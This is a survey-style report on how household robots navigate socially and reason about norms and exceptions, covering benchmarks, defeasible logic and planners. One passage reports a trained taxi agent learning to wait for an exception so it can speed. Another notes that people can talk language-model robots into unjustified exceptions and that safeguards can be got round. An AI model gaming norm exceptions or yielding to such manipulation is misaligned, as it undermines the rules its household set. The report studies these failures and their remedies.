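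The method can learn only about features that the designer has listed. If none of them represents conversations, it might attribute people's detours around a conversation to a dislike of the middle of the room. It also learns how people move around one another, which may differ from how they want a robot to move around them. Ana may let Cleo squeeze past her chair but not want a heavy machine to do so. Many researchers therefore use SCAND, a dataset of robots that people steered by joystick across a university campus. Those paths reflect how the operators thought a robot should behave, which is closer to what is needed, but the people the robots passed didn't choose the paths.

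### The narrow corridor

Homes often lack the space that these models assume. In a corridor 1.0 m wide, a robot and a person who are each 0.5 m across can pass with their centres at most 0.5 m apart. A robot with a fixed rule of keeping its centre 1.2 m from everyone else's needs a corridor at least 1.7 m wide to pass someone. In the narrower corridor, it stops whenever it meets a person and has no plan for what to do next.

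Reducing the limit to 0.5 m isn't a solution either. The centres would be far enough apart to meet the limit, but there would be no gap between the robot and the person. If Ben turned sideways and took up only 0.3 m, the gap would be 0.2 m, but he would have to stand with his back to the wall to let the robot pass.

The cost field fails in the opposite way. An important errand can outweigh any finite penalty, including a cost of 7.1, and the planner will then let the robot brush past Ben. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, a survey published in June (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026), describes a planner with both a minimum distance, which the robot may never break, and a weighted social cost. In a home, it makes sense to set the minimum to prevent contact and leave comfort to the social cost. With a minimum of 0.6 m, the robot could still work beside Ben at the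 kitchen counter, but it would correctly rule out passing him in the corridor.

### Waiting, announcing and turning back

Once passing is ruled out, one of them has to give way. Suppose the corridor is 5 m long, the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, and Ana enters from the far end at 1 m/s. With these invented speeds, the delay to Ana depends on how far in the robot already is:

| Robot's position | Delay to Ana if it turns back | Delay to Ana if it carries on while she waits |
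|---|---|---|
| 1 m in | None | 8 seconds |
| 2.5 m in | None | 5 seconds |
| 4 m in | 3 seconds | 2 seconds |

Turning back is better for Ana until the robot is about 3.75 m in. After that, a robot that always gave way would delay her longer than one that finished its path. If she is carrying something hot, though, the robot should still back out, because whether she has to stand holding it matters more than the extra second.

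If a robot can see someone coming toward a doorway, it should wait before entering. It should wait beside the doorway, because stopping in the opening would block it. Two people who meet at a door sometimes both stop, and a robot that stops whenever a person stops can get stuck in the same way. Cai and colleagues stress legible motion, which lets people infer where the robot is going. The person can more easily see that they may go first if the robot pulls over early and stays there instead of creeping forward and stopping again.

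The robot's announcements are most useful when Ana can't see it, such as at a blind corner or when it approaches from behind. A short sound is usually enough. If it says "Excuse me", the robot is also asking her to move, so it should say this only when it has no other way through, and not outside Dev's room while he is asleep.

Several of these responses may be acceptable in the same situation. In *MAction-SocialNav* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two annotators ranked the acceptable actions in 789 scenes instead of marking one as correct. They removed actions that would cause a collision, then preferred those that kept a comfortable distance, then those that made the most progress. They included stopping only when it was necessary or as a fallback. That ranking suits a busy pavement, but stopping should rank higher in a home, where a robot carrying laundry rarely needs to hurry.

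### How well VLMs read social scenes

To use the features in the sofa example, the robot must recognise that Ana and Ben are talking. A VLM can do this without a designer defining what counts as a conversation. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well VLMs understand such scenes, with 4,968 multiple-choice questions about 60 clips from SCAND. Each clip lasts 2.5 seconds and shows 6.65 people on average. Software numbered the people in the images and added a view from above.

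Some questions were about where people were, some about how they moved, and others about whether and how they were interacting with the robot. At least five people answered the questions for each clip. A model's score is the average share of those people whose answer it matched. Since people often disagreed, even someone who always gave the most popular answer would score only 0.74:

| | All questions | Position | Movement | Interaction |
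|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The best VLM did about as well as an average person and slightly worse than the hand-written rules. Munje and colleagues conclude that these models were not ready for the task. The comparison with the average person is more favorable to the models, although some online participants may have answered carelessly. The rules had the advantage of working directly from people's measured positions. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

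Compared with people, simple rules did best on the interaction questions, where one might expect a language model to be most useful. Much of what counts as interaction in a crowd is avoiding or yielding to others, which a program can detect from positions. It would be harder to write rules that distinguish Cleo waiting for the robot to pass from Cleo standing still to read a message, and the benchmark provides little evidence of how VLMs would compare with rules in such cases.

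### From a judgment to a movement

Cai and colleagues sort existing systems by what the VLM gives the rest of the robot:

| What the VLM supplies | Example in Ana's house |
|---|---|
| A choice among proposed paths | "Take the path round the sofa" |
| A score that becomes a cost | A high cost for passing in front of the television |
| Labels on a map | Where the dining table is |
| An intermediate guide, such as waypoints | A point beside the door at which to wait |
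| An action | "Stop" |

They favour designs in which the VLM supplies social judgment and a conventional controller handles the driving. Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, built a system that chooses among proposed paths. It works as follows:

1. A camera and a laser scanner locate people and obstacles. Software predicts where the people will be over the next 2.4 seconds and marks those places as costly on a map.
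2. A planner finds several collision-free paths to the goal, some of them deliberately indirect. It drops near-duplicates and keeps three to six.
3. The system draws the paths on the camera image. A VLM describes each one, picks the one that least disturbs what people are doing, and gives a reason.
4. A fast controller drives the robot and keeps avoiding people, using the chosen path as a guide.

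GPT-4o was good at judging the paths but too slow, so Fang and colleagues trained a smaller model on 4,851 of its choices. They tested the system on Spot, a four-legged robot, in four kinds of social scene. The system spent less time in people's personal space than several earlier methods did, and it never entered areas that people were using, such as the space between a photographer and the people posing.

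The system would need two changes for use in a home. The small model still ran on a separate server that received the robot's camera images, and Dev might not want pictures of him in a dressing gown to leave the robot. The VLM also chooses only among paths to the goal, so it can't choose to wait by the door until Ana has come through.

### Delay

According to Cai and colleagues, a VLM typically takes from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds to respond, while a controller often needs to update at least ten times a second. If the VLM takes two seconds, Ana can walk 2 m in that time, far enough to clear the doorway in the robot's query.

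In Fang and colleagues' system, the planner produces new paths from the robot's current position while the vision-language model (VLM) is still choosing among earlier ones. When the VLM answers, the robot takes the new path closest to the one it chose. This works if the scene has changed only a little in the meantime.

*TIC-VLA* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the controller the age of the VLM's guidance and how far the robot has moved since. Training delays the guidance by up to 10 seconds, so the controller learns how much to rely on it. The reward covers reaching the goal, making progress, avoiding collisions and keeping a suitable speed, but not etiquette, so the method addresses the delay and leaves etiquette to the VLM.

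Another remedy is to query the VLM less often. Bu and colleagues query it only when someone turns to look at the robot or when the robot comes within 1.2 m of a person who hasn't looked. This reduced queries from 487 to 129 in their café data. A smaller model also helps. The one in *MAction-SocialNav* handles about 1.5 images a second, but its top choice was acceptable in only 76% of 79 test scenes.

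Delay matters more for some questions than for others. Ana and Ben's conversation may last ten minutes, so an answer that is three seconds old is almost certainly still right, but the answer to who should go through the door first can change in half a second. The VLM can therefore determine in the background which parts of the room to avoid, while ordinary software that tracks people's movements determines when the robot should stop.

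### Learning manners without a VLM at run time

In *HUMAIN* (July 2026), Song, Le and colleagues avoided the delay by leaving out the VLM. They first trained a large "teacher" network on about 12,000 samples from SCAND. The teacher received camera images, the robot's past movements, and the positions of people's heads, torsos, arms and legs, since posture can show that someone is about to turn. They then trained a small "student" network to reproduce the teacher's internal representation and the operator's path using only images and a goal.

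On about 2,000 new samples, the student's predicted path over the next three seconds was on average 0.578 m from the one the operator took, compared with 0.753 m for the best of four earlier methods. However, HUMAIN received the goal as coordinates, while three of the four earlier methods received only a picture of it. Song and colleagues say this largely explains why HUMAIN was more accurate at the end of the path. Training the teacher without body posture data increased the student's average distance from the operator's path by only 7 mm, to 0.585 m.

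An average error of 0.58 m is more than the width of the robot in the corridor example. Some of the error may come from going faster or slower along the right path, but a robot that strayed this far sideways would hit the wall. The score treats the operator's path as the only correct one, so passing Ben politely on his left counts as an error if the operator went right. It also doesn't measure whether the people nearby were comfortable. In trials on a wheeled robot, HUMAIN steered away from people who approached diagonally, but Song and colleagues give no success rates and say it isn't yet reliable enough for general use.

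### Knowing to be careful and moving carefully

Bae and colleagues' benchmark, published in October 2026, has 625 runs in simulated homes with five kitchen layouts. In each run, the robot drives past something living (such as a baby or a dog), fragile (such as a vase) or robust (such as a cushion). Within each comparison, the route and the obstacle's position stay the same, so any difference in movement should come from what the obstacle is.

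An index from −1 to 1 measures whether the robot is most careful around living things and least careful around robust objects. A robot that treats everything alike should score about 0. The ranges cover the different models tested with each design:

| Design | Successful runs without a collision | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs movements directly | 41–58% | −0.60 to −0.26 |
| VLM picks the next waypoint | 78–90% | −0.14 to 0.13 |
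| VLM writes a program with distances and speeds | 95–99.5% | 0.17 to 0.49 |

The negative scores in the top row are based on only 6 of the 35 combinations of layout and route, because the models rarely all succeeded without a collision. All the models were small enough to run on a robot, so larger ones may do better.

Bae and colleagues then examined why one VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, scored only 0.38 when it wrote the program. When they asked it just for suitable distances and speeds, it scored 0.98, so it could tell that a baby calls for more care than a cushion. When it wrote the whole program at once, the values in the program scored 0.45. Asking for the values separately raised that score to 0.97, but the robot's movement improved only to 0.39.

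The remaining problem, which occurred in every run, was that the gap the robot had to keep from a child left it outside the zone where it was meant to slow down. Suppose a program makes a robot with a radius of 0.25 m keep a gap of 0.5 m from a child and slow down when its centre is within 0.6 m of the child. Its centre never comes closer than 0.75 m, so it never slows down. When the model chose the gap before deciding where the robot should slow down, the speed limit could take effect in 59% of runs and the index rose to 0.58. A manufacturer should therefore test how the robot moves, because a model can answer questions about babies sensibly and still set a speed limit that never applies.

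### Shared norms and personal distances

In Ana's house, nobody walks between two people who are talking if there is another way round. This is a household norm by the tests for telling norms from preferences, because it applies to guests and Dev might object even when he isn't in the conversation. The robot needs only one version of the norm, which it can learn from everyone's paths together, as in the sofa example.

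The norm still needs limits. If Ana calls from the kitchen to Ben in the living room, the whole hall lies between them, but nobody expects the robot to wait until they finish. The norm probably also covers the space between Cleo and the television, even though only one person is involved. A VLM may be better than a formula at recognising such cases.

How close the robot may come differs from person to person. A household average would be too close for some residents and needlessly distant for others, and a national average would be even less reliable for any one resident. The robot can start with the same distance for everyone, such as 1.0 m, and adjust it for each person. If the starting distance has the weight of two observations and Ben comes up to 0.6 m four times to take things from the robot, his distance becomes (2 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.6) / 6 = 0.73 m. If Cleo moves away four times until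 the robot is 1.3 m from her, hers becomes 1.2 m.

The robot should be careful about what it treats as evidence of a person's preferred distance. If Ben stays seated while it passes 0.8 m away, he may be comfortable, asleep or too polite to move. Encounters in the corridor shouldn't count, because he can't choose his distance there. Ben may also be happy to take a mug from the robot at 0.6 m but dislike having it that close while he reads, so the robot should keep separate figures for handing things over and for passing. If Cleo says "not so close", her words should outweigh any such observations.

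In the cost field, the distance each person wants the robot to keep can set the width of their hill, while the norm about conversations adds a cost between the people talking. If Cleo later decides that she doesn't mind the robot being close, the robot narrows her hill but still goes around her conversations.

### From campuses to homes

Most of this evidence comes from public places. SCAND was recorded on one campus, and Cai and colleagues warn that it may reflect local habits. Fang and colleagues also trained their model with goals 13 to 14.5 m ahead, and HUMAIN used 15 m, which is longer than most living rooms. Over such a distance, a robot can avoid someone by changing course slightly, but in a kitchen it may have to stop, reverse or come back later.

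Predicting where people will walk, recognising conversations, and keeping a fast controller separate from a slow VLM are useful both on a campus and in a home. The distances a robot keeps from people and the balance it strikes between politeness and progress probably need to be learned again for the home. A campus robot passes strangers once, while a household robot passes the same few people many times a day, so it repeats any small annoyance but also has many chances to correct it.

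A household robot can often avoid moving around people by choosing when to move, whereas a delivery robot on a pavement has to get through the crowd. If someone is cooking and the robot only has to empty the dishwasher, it can wait until they have left the kitchen.

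## Working out which norms apply and when an exception holds

A robot that has learned to knock at closed doors may still walk in on Dev because it didn't notice that his door was closed. To use a learned norm, the robot has to recognise the situation and then match it to the conditions of the norms it knows. If a norm's conditions hold, the norm is activated, and the robot must check whether an exception also holds.

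Norms can also become active in the middle of a task, so a robot that checks them only before setting out can miss some. Ribino and Lodato describe a scenario in which a robot goes to collect a parcel from a post office. On the way it bumps into someone, which activates a norm to apologise. Later it sits down on a free chair, and gives the chair up when an elderly person arrives.

### What counts as what

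A camera can detect a closed door, but the norm is about privacy. A constitutive rule connects the two by specifying that, in this house, a closed bedroom door counts as a request for privacy. The philosopher John Searle described such rules as turning brute facts into institutional ones. Alcaraz writes them as C(A, B | Y), meaning that A counts as B in context Y. For example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing it if the person isn't the shop's manager.

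Ana's household might have these constitutive rules:

| What the robot detects | What it counts as | Context |
|---|---|---|
| A closed door | A request for privacy | The room is an occupied bedroom or a bathroom |
| Cleo talking with nobody else in the room | A phone call | She pauses as if listening |
| A dark room at noon | Dev is asleep | He worked last night |

If Dev starts hanging a scarf on the handle when he wants to be left alone, the family can add one constitutive rule and leave the privacy norm as it is. Separate rules also help people find out what went wrong. If the robot walks in on Dev, its camera may have misread the door, or it may lack the scarf rule or the privacy norm, and each fault needs a different repair. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with scene descriptions suggested that current planners often fail at recognition.

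Constitutive rules can build on one another, but Alcaraz advises against long chains because they are hard to design. Errors also accumulate along a chain. If each of three links is right 95% of the time, all three are right only 86% of the time.

### Activated, defeated and violated norms

Alcaraz distinguishes a norm that doesn't apply from one that applies but has an exception. Take a prohibition F(p | q), which forbids p when q is true. The norm is activated when the agent can infer q from what it knows. Another norm may permit p in some situation r, and if the agent can infer r as well, the prohibition is defeated. Doing p then fails to comply with the prohibition but doesn't violate it. For Dev's door, the possibilities are:

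| Situation | Status of the norm | If the robot enters |
|---|---|---|
| The door is open | Not activated | No norm about closed doors is at stake |
| The door is closed | Activated | Violation |
| The door is closed, and Dev hasn't answered after a crash | Activated but defeated | Non-compliance without a violation |

The robot may enter in both the top and bottom rows, but it should behave differently in each. After a crash, Dev's wish for privacy still matters. The robot should look only for signs that he is hurt, explain why it came in, and leave if he is fine.

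### A chain of exceptions

Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Ordinary logic handles these badly, because a new fact can never remove a conclusion that already follows. Defeasible logic allows this, and its deontic version applies it to what is forbidden, permitted or required. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) describes a theory in this logic as a set of facts, a set of rules, and a superiority relation, which ranks pairs of conflicting rules. Dev's door might have these:

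```
c1: the door is closed                         ⇒ Dev requests privacy
r1: Dev requests privacy, no permission given  ⇒ forbidden to enter
r2: crash inside, no answer to a knock         ⇒ permitted to enter
r3: Dev has said he is moving furniture
    with headphones on                         ⇒ forbidden to enter
r4: a call for help from inside                ⇒ permitted to enter

priorities: r2 > r1, r3 > r2, r4 > r1, r4 > r3
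```

A rule fires when its conditions hold. When rules with opposite conclusions fire, a conclusion stands only if every rule against it loses to some rule in its favour. Suppose the robot learns one fact at a time and keeps the earlier ones:

| New fact | Rules about entering that fire | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The door is closed | r1 | Forbidden |
| There is a crash inside | r1 | Forbidden, so the robot knocks |
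| Nobody answers | r1, r2 | Permitted, because r2 outranks r1 |
| The robot finds Dev's message about furniture and headphones | r1, r2, r3 | Forbidden, because r3 outranks r2 |
| Dev calls for help | r1, r2, r3, r4 | Permitted, because r4 outranks r1 and r3 |

Dev's message explains both the crash and the silence, so neither is a good reason to go in anymore. The logic also has defeaters, which can block a conclusion but can't establish the opposite one. r3 has to be a full rule rather than a defeater because it restores the prohibition.

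Designers can easily get the priorities wrong. If the designer forgot r2 > r1, neither rule would override the other after the unanswered knock, so the robot could not derive that entering is forbidden or that it is permitted. Whether it then enters depends on the kind of permission it needs. A strong permission comes from a rule, while a weak permission is just the absence of a prohibition. A robot that accepted weak permissions would enter because of the designer's mistake, so it is safer to require a strong permission for a bedroom.

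### The trouble with "unless"

People usually express such chains of exceptions with "unless". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives the example of a care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot opens them unless the user is undressed. In that case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is also highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

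Software can misread a sentence like this. Logicians often translate "unless" as "or", so "stay out unless there is a crash" becomes "stay out, or there is a crash". With a second exception, Dev's norm becomes "stay out, or there is an unanswered crash, or Dev is moving furniture". A robot could then satisfy the sentence by walking in whenever Dev moved furniture, which is the opposite of what he meant. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that different ways of grouping the "or"s aren't equivalent either, and replaces "unless" with if-then-else:

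```
if there was a crash and no answer:
    if Dev is moving furniture with headphones on: stay out
    else: the robot may enter
else: stay out
```

When a robot checks for exceptions also matters. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a rule language in which one rule requires a care robot to examine a patient within five minutes of meeting them, unless the patient is stressed. The exception applies only if the patient is stressed when the rule triggers, so another rule would be needed for a patient who becomes stressed two minutes later. A household robot should therefore check for exceptions again just before it acts, since Dev may answer while the robot's hand is on the door.

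### Training an agent to respect exceptions

A planner could work through such rules before every action. Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, uses them to train an agent instead. After each action, a component called the judge does the following:

1. It turns the new state into simple facts, such as "on the road" or "car park within 40 m".
2. It applies constitutive rules to the facts to produce arguments. Each stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police, has its own rules.
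3. It works out which arguments survive. An argument survives if nothing attacks it, or if surviving arguments defeat everything that does.
4. If the norm is among the surviving arguments and the agent hasn't complied with it, the judge sends the agent −1. Otherwise it sends 0.

Alcaraz's example is a self-driving taxi that has stopped on a city road. A norm forbids stopping there, but taxis are exempt unless there is a parking space nearby, so a taxi that stops beside a half-empty car park violates the norm. The reasoning about Dev's door also goes from a norm to an exception to a condition that cancels the exception.

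The agent learns two values for each action, its expected reward and its expected number of violations. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the most rewarding of those. In the example, the taxi is about to collect a passenger who is standing near a parking space:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
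| Drive to the space at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive to the space at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. Unlike a finite penalty, this method doesn't let a large reward outweigh a violation. In a simulated town of 10 by 10 squares, the trained taxi earned 77 out of a possible 79 points and committed no violations.

But the taxi also learned to exploit an exception. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and a late taxi could exceed the speed limit. When Alcaraz removed the penalty for waiting before a pickup, the taxi waited for evening so it could speed. This is the norm avoidance described earlier, and the judge had no violation to report. A robot trained this way to fetch chargers might learn to wait outside Dev's door until he dropped something.

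Alcaraz's remedy is to have the agent track whether it helped cause an exception. The agent counts as responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. Alcaraz compared three versions of the remedy on six small test cases. In one, a tram could dawdle at a stop and then speed because it was late. An agent that only maximised reward behaved as intended in one case, while the three versions did so in four, five and all six. Alcaraz built the cases to fit the definition of norm avoidance, so they show that the remedy works as designed but not that it covers the loopholes of a real home.

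A more practical obstacle to using π-NoCCHIO in a home is that nobody can add a new norm without training the agent again, and a household may want a new one at any time. After training, a person can only switch known norms on or off, and the taxi agent obeyed such changes in a further test.

### Exceptions added in conversation

The planner by Olson and colleagues accepts new norms as people state them. The earlier example of Dev's laundry describes its rules about the order and breadth of these statements. Each plan also has a precondition that the person concerned permits the action. Before acting, the agent tries to prove that permission from what the person has said, and if it can't, it treats the action as forbidden.

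This is negation as failure, which means treating a statement as false when one can't prove it. It makes exceptions easy to add. Dev can say "stay out of my room" and later add "you can come in if you hear a crash and I don't answer" without anyone rewriting the first statement. For harmless actions such as walking or sitting, Olson and colleagues suggest the opposite default, letting the agent act unless it can prove that someone forbids the action.

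Their rules compare how broad the forbidden and permitted actions are, and when the person spoke. They don't compare how specific the circumstances are, which matters for the furniture exception. Suppose Dev makes these two statements after banning the robot from his room:

- "You can come in if you hear a crash and I don't answer."
- "Don't come in while I'm moving furniture with headphones on."

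If he makes them in this order, the later ban overrides the permission and the robot stays out while he moves furniture. If he reverses them, the permission overrides the ban and the robot goes in, although he surely meant the same thing. The logic in the previous example avoids this problem only because its designer ranked r3 above r2 by hand.

The planner also uses norms only to block plans. If Dev says "you must check on me if you hear a crash", the robot learns that it may check, but it doesn't adopt checking as a goal.

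SocialBot, the agent built on this planner, answered all 1,536 of its generated test dialogues correctly. In each dialogue, one user states two preferences and two norms, then another user asks a question. The dialogues cover every combination of conflict and wording that the researchers' template allows. The researchers note that an agent choosing at random among the five possible replies would almost never answer every dialogue correctly, but this comparison is not very informative because SocialBot follows rules rather than guessing.

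A perfect score on an exhaustive set is good evidence that the program has no bugs within that set, but it shows less about conversation. Each dialogue has only two norms, so the test can't include an exception to an exception. The program also never has to work out from a camera or microphone whether a condition holds.

The researchers also wrote the correct answers themselves, so the score doesn't show that users would agree with those answers. In one example, Karli tells the agent to share her health conditions with her children, and later says "Do not share my medical records." Under the rules, her children lose access, though she may have been thinking only of strangers.

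### Recognising exceptions in pictures

A learned model needs no list of exceptions. Han, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!*, tested whether models could recognise exceptions from images. Their benchmark, NormLens, pairs about 2,000 photos with actions that are usually fine, such as reading a book. Five people judged whether each action was wrong, okay or impossible in the situation shown. On 934 of the pairs, everyone whose judgment passed a later check agreed. The table gives the percentage of those pairs that each system judged as people did:

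| System | Wrong actions | Okay actions | Impossible actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "okay" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 33.3 |
| LLaVA, a VLM | 3.2 | 98.6 | 1.0 | 34.3 |
| InstructBLIP, the best VLM | 24.6 | 98.6 | 2.5 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4, told only the action | 30.5 | 97.4 | 1.8 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4, with a caption written by a VLM | 61.5 | 73.7 | 88.9 | 74.7 |

Vision-language models from 2023 mostly applied the default norm and missed the exceptions. GPT-4 did much better when given a caption, but it still missed more than a third of the wrong actions.

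Han and colleagues suspected that poor captions caused some of the errors, so they gave ChatGPT accurate descriptions instead. It then caught 80.2% of the wrong actions, up from 71.1%, and they conclude that visual ability is crucial. But ChatGPT also got worse at the other two kinds of action, so its average fell from 63.9% to 60.7%. A likely reason is that the researchers had kept only situations that ChatGPT judged wrong from a written description, so it tended to repeat that judgment when it saw similar text.

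ChatGPT had judged all 934 actions wrong, but people judged only 187 of them wrong. The photos didn't always match the written descriptions, which explains some of the gap. Still, a model that finds exceptions where people see none would be a nuisance in a home. Training on 90,000 generated examples had a similar effect. One language model improved on wrong and impossible actions, but its score on okay actions fell from 99.1% to 64.0%.

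Later tests suggest that recognising objects is no longer the main difficulty. In the 2025 video test by Rezaei and colleagues, reasoning about norms caused far more errors than perception did, although the task differed from the one in NormLens. In Zhao and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the planner could see the running tap but often needed someone to mention it, which suggests that a planner can also fail between perceiving something and reasoning about it.

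### Explicit rules and learned judgment

People can inspect explicit rules before anything goes wrong. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that checks a set of rules for several faults. For example, a set is too restrictive if the robot can't do something desirable without breaking a rule, and insufficient if the robot can follow every rule and still do something undesirable.

The rules for Dev's door have both faults. If Dev texts "come in" while he is still moving furniture, r1 no longer fires, but r3 still keeps the robot out. The designer should add "no permission given" to r3 as well. Once r2 has let the robot in after a crash, no rule stops it from taking the charger.

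A checker can find such faults only if they can be expressed in terms the designer has supplied. If water runs out from under Dev's closed door, r1 still keeps the robot out, because nobody wrote an exception for water. A language model would probably identify the problem, since models did well on the written emergencies Shen and colleagues used.

Explicit rules can also fail when a person doesn't respond. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* gives a sample rule that stops the care robot ALMI from calling the emergency services if the person doesn't assent. If the software treated silence as a lack of assent, ALMI wouldn't call for help for an unconscious person unless another rule covered the case.

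People can talk a robot that relies on learned judgment into making an unjustified exception. Ben might claim that he heard a crash, or that Dev is always happy to lend his charger. Olson and colleagues call language models manipulable and cite two papers on getting round ChatGPT's safeguards. A robot that follows explicit rules can also be manipulated if it accepts people's claims as facts. Tan and colleagues' rule-based robot threw away one user's object because another user claimed to own it.

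Even a robot that judges exceptions fairly accurately would often accept false ones, because most claims of an emergency are probably false. Suppose people give the robot 40 reasons a year to enter a closed room, and two are genuine. If it judges 95% of each kind correctly, it will accept an average of 1.9 genuine reasons and 1.9 false ones, so half of its entries will be unjustified.

The two approaches work better together. The model can detect an exception that nobody wrote down, while explicit rules specify what evidence the robot needs before it acts on one. The evidence could be a sound from the robot's own microphone for a crash, or a message from Dev's phone for a waiver. Ben can't supply either by talking. Without that evidence, the robot can still do something that needs no exception, such as phoning Dev or asking Ana to look.

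### Expired permissions and lapsed norms

An exception that held yesterday may no longer hold today. Olson and colleagues' time stamps record only which statement came first, so if Dev said "you can come in tonight" and the system stored it without the date, the permission would last until he contradicted it. Alcaraz describes earlier work by Meneguzzi and Luck that gives each norm a condition for expiring as well as one for becoming active. Permissions in a home can end in several ways:

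| What Dev said | When the permission ends |
|---|---|
| "You can come in tonight" | In the morning |
| "Go in and take the charger" | When the robot has taken it |
| "Come in if there's a crash and I don't answer" | For each crash, when the robot knows that he is all right |
| "You can collect my laundry" | When he withdraws it or moves out |

When the robot stores a permission, it should work out when it expires, and ask if it can't. "You can come in" might mean only this time or from now on, and for a bedroom the robot should assume it means only this time.

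Open-ended permissions can also go out of date without anyone mentioning it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that Dev stops wanting the robot to collect his laundry and doesn't say so. After six months, the probability that he still wants it is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. With these invented numbers, the robot should check with him about twice a year.

A robot can also make the opposite mistake and keep following a restriction that has ended, as two models did with Grandma's ceremony food in the test by Kim and colleagues. Opening Dev's door only deactivates the norm about closed doors, which will apply again when he shuts it, but Grandma had ended the restriction itself, so the robot needed to update its record.

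A robot will find it harder to tell that a norm has lapsed if nobody announces it. Suppose the household kept quiet in the mornings because Dev worked nights, and he has moved to day shifts. The original reason is gone, but Ana may have come to like the quiet. If Ben starts playing the radio at eight and nobody objects, the norm may have lapsed, or the others may be putting up with him. The robot should ask them before vacuuming at that hour.

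## Deciding what to do when norms, instructions and people conflict

At a quarter past ten one evening, Ben spills cereal in the hall and asks the robot to vacuum it up, because his mother arrives early the next morning. The household doesn't allow vacuuming after ten. The robot has found no exception that would remove the conflict, so it can't both keep the norm and do exactly what Ben asked. It should usually try its remaining options in this order:

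1. Reach the same goal another way. The robot can sweep up the cereal with a brush.
2. Wait. If Ben's mother were coming at noon, the robot could vacuum in the morning.
3. Ask. The others at home might agree to two minutes of noise.
4. Do part of the task. The robot can pick up the larger pieces and leave the dust.
5. Refuse, and do so at once, so that Ben has time to sweep the floor himself.

Planners often miss the first option. In NormAct, even planners that had the exact rule gave up either the goal or the norm in about a fifth of trials. The order can also change. For example, if Ben had dropped a glass, waiting until morning would be a poor choice.

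### When to ask

Suppose the robot has a quiet handheld vacuum and isn't sure whether the norm covers it. Let p be the probability that using it is forbidden. In this invented example, breaking the norm costs 10, a question costs 1, and needlessly leaving a permitted task undone costs 4. The expected costs are:

- Use the vacuum: 10p
- Leave the cereal: 4(1 − p)
- Ask: 1

Asking is better than vacuuming when p is above 0.1, and better than leaving the cereal when p is below 0.75. Between those limits, the robot should ask. If a violation costs v, a question q and an undone task u, the limits are q/v and 1 − q/u:

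| Question | Violation | Task left undone | Ask when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0.1 and 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.05 and 0.875 |
| 1 | 40 | 4 | 0.025 and 0.75 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.1 and 0.95 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | Never |

A smaller penalty for asking widens the range at both ends. A more serious violation reduces only the lower limit, so the robot asks in cases where it would otherwise have gone ahead. In the last row the limits have crossed, so the robot should not ask at all. It should vacuum if p is below 0.29 and otherwise leave the cereal. Asking Ana a question while she is reading might carry a penalty of 1, but a question that wakes Dev could easily carry a penalty of 3.

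The calculation assumes the answer is correct. If one answer in ten is wrong and the robot follows it anyway, the range in the first row shrinks to between 0.15 and 0.57.

### Weighing one norm against another

Asking what the norms are won't help a robot that already knows them and has to break one. The simulated vacuum cleaner of Kasenberg and Scheutz, described earlier, can suspend a norm for a step, for a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The norm's automaton then stays in the same state, as if that step had not happened. The planner minimises the total penalty, with each step counting for 1% less than the one before.

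Because the robot incurs a penalty for every step it spends violating a norm, it can choose a short violation over a long one. It suspends its duty to clean while it recharges, since a flat battery would end its cleaning for good. When a puddle would damage it but will dry up in three steps, the robot waits, because the penalty is 2.97 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming. When it finds broken glass and can't warn anyone, the penalty for leaving the glass for even one step is at least 5,001, because a person may walk in and get hurt. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass despite the damage to itself.

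The discount rate can change the robot's choice even when the glass, the person and the norms stay the same. In the version with a phone call, described earlier, the robot warns the person and leaves the glass on the floor, for a total penalty of about 104. Of this, 100 is for neglecting the cleaning duty forever, which is the duty's weight of 1 divided by 1 − 0.99. If the designer had made each step count for only 0.4% less than the last, instead of 1%, the penalty for permanent neglect would be 250. The robot would then vacuum up the glass and damage itself, for a penalty of 200. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable.

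### Learning the weights from behaviour

Kasenberg and Scheutz set those weights by hand. In a companion paper, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, estimate them from behaviour. The method starts with a list of norms and does the following:

1. Guess a set of weights that add up to 1.
2. Work out how someone with those weights would act. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(−β × its expected violation cost), where a larger β means fewer mistakes.
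3. Compare this prediction Q with the observed behaviour P by their relative entropy, Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when they match.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and repeat.

They tested it on a simulated agent in a grid of nine cells. The agent had one norm to stay in a corner cell and another to avoid the cell on the direct way there. As the second norm's weight rose, the agent switched abruptly from going straight through to taking a short detour, then a long one, and finally to not going to the corner at all. The method identified the right pattern in all four cases and reproduced the agent's behaviour exactly in three. It didn't recover the weights themselves, estimating 0.67 and 0.33 when both were 0.5.

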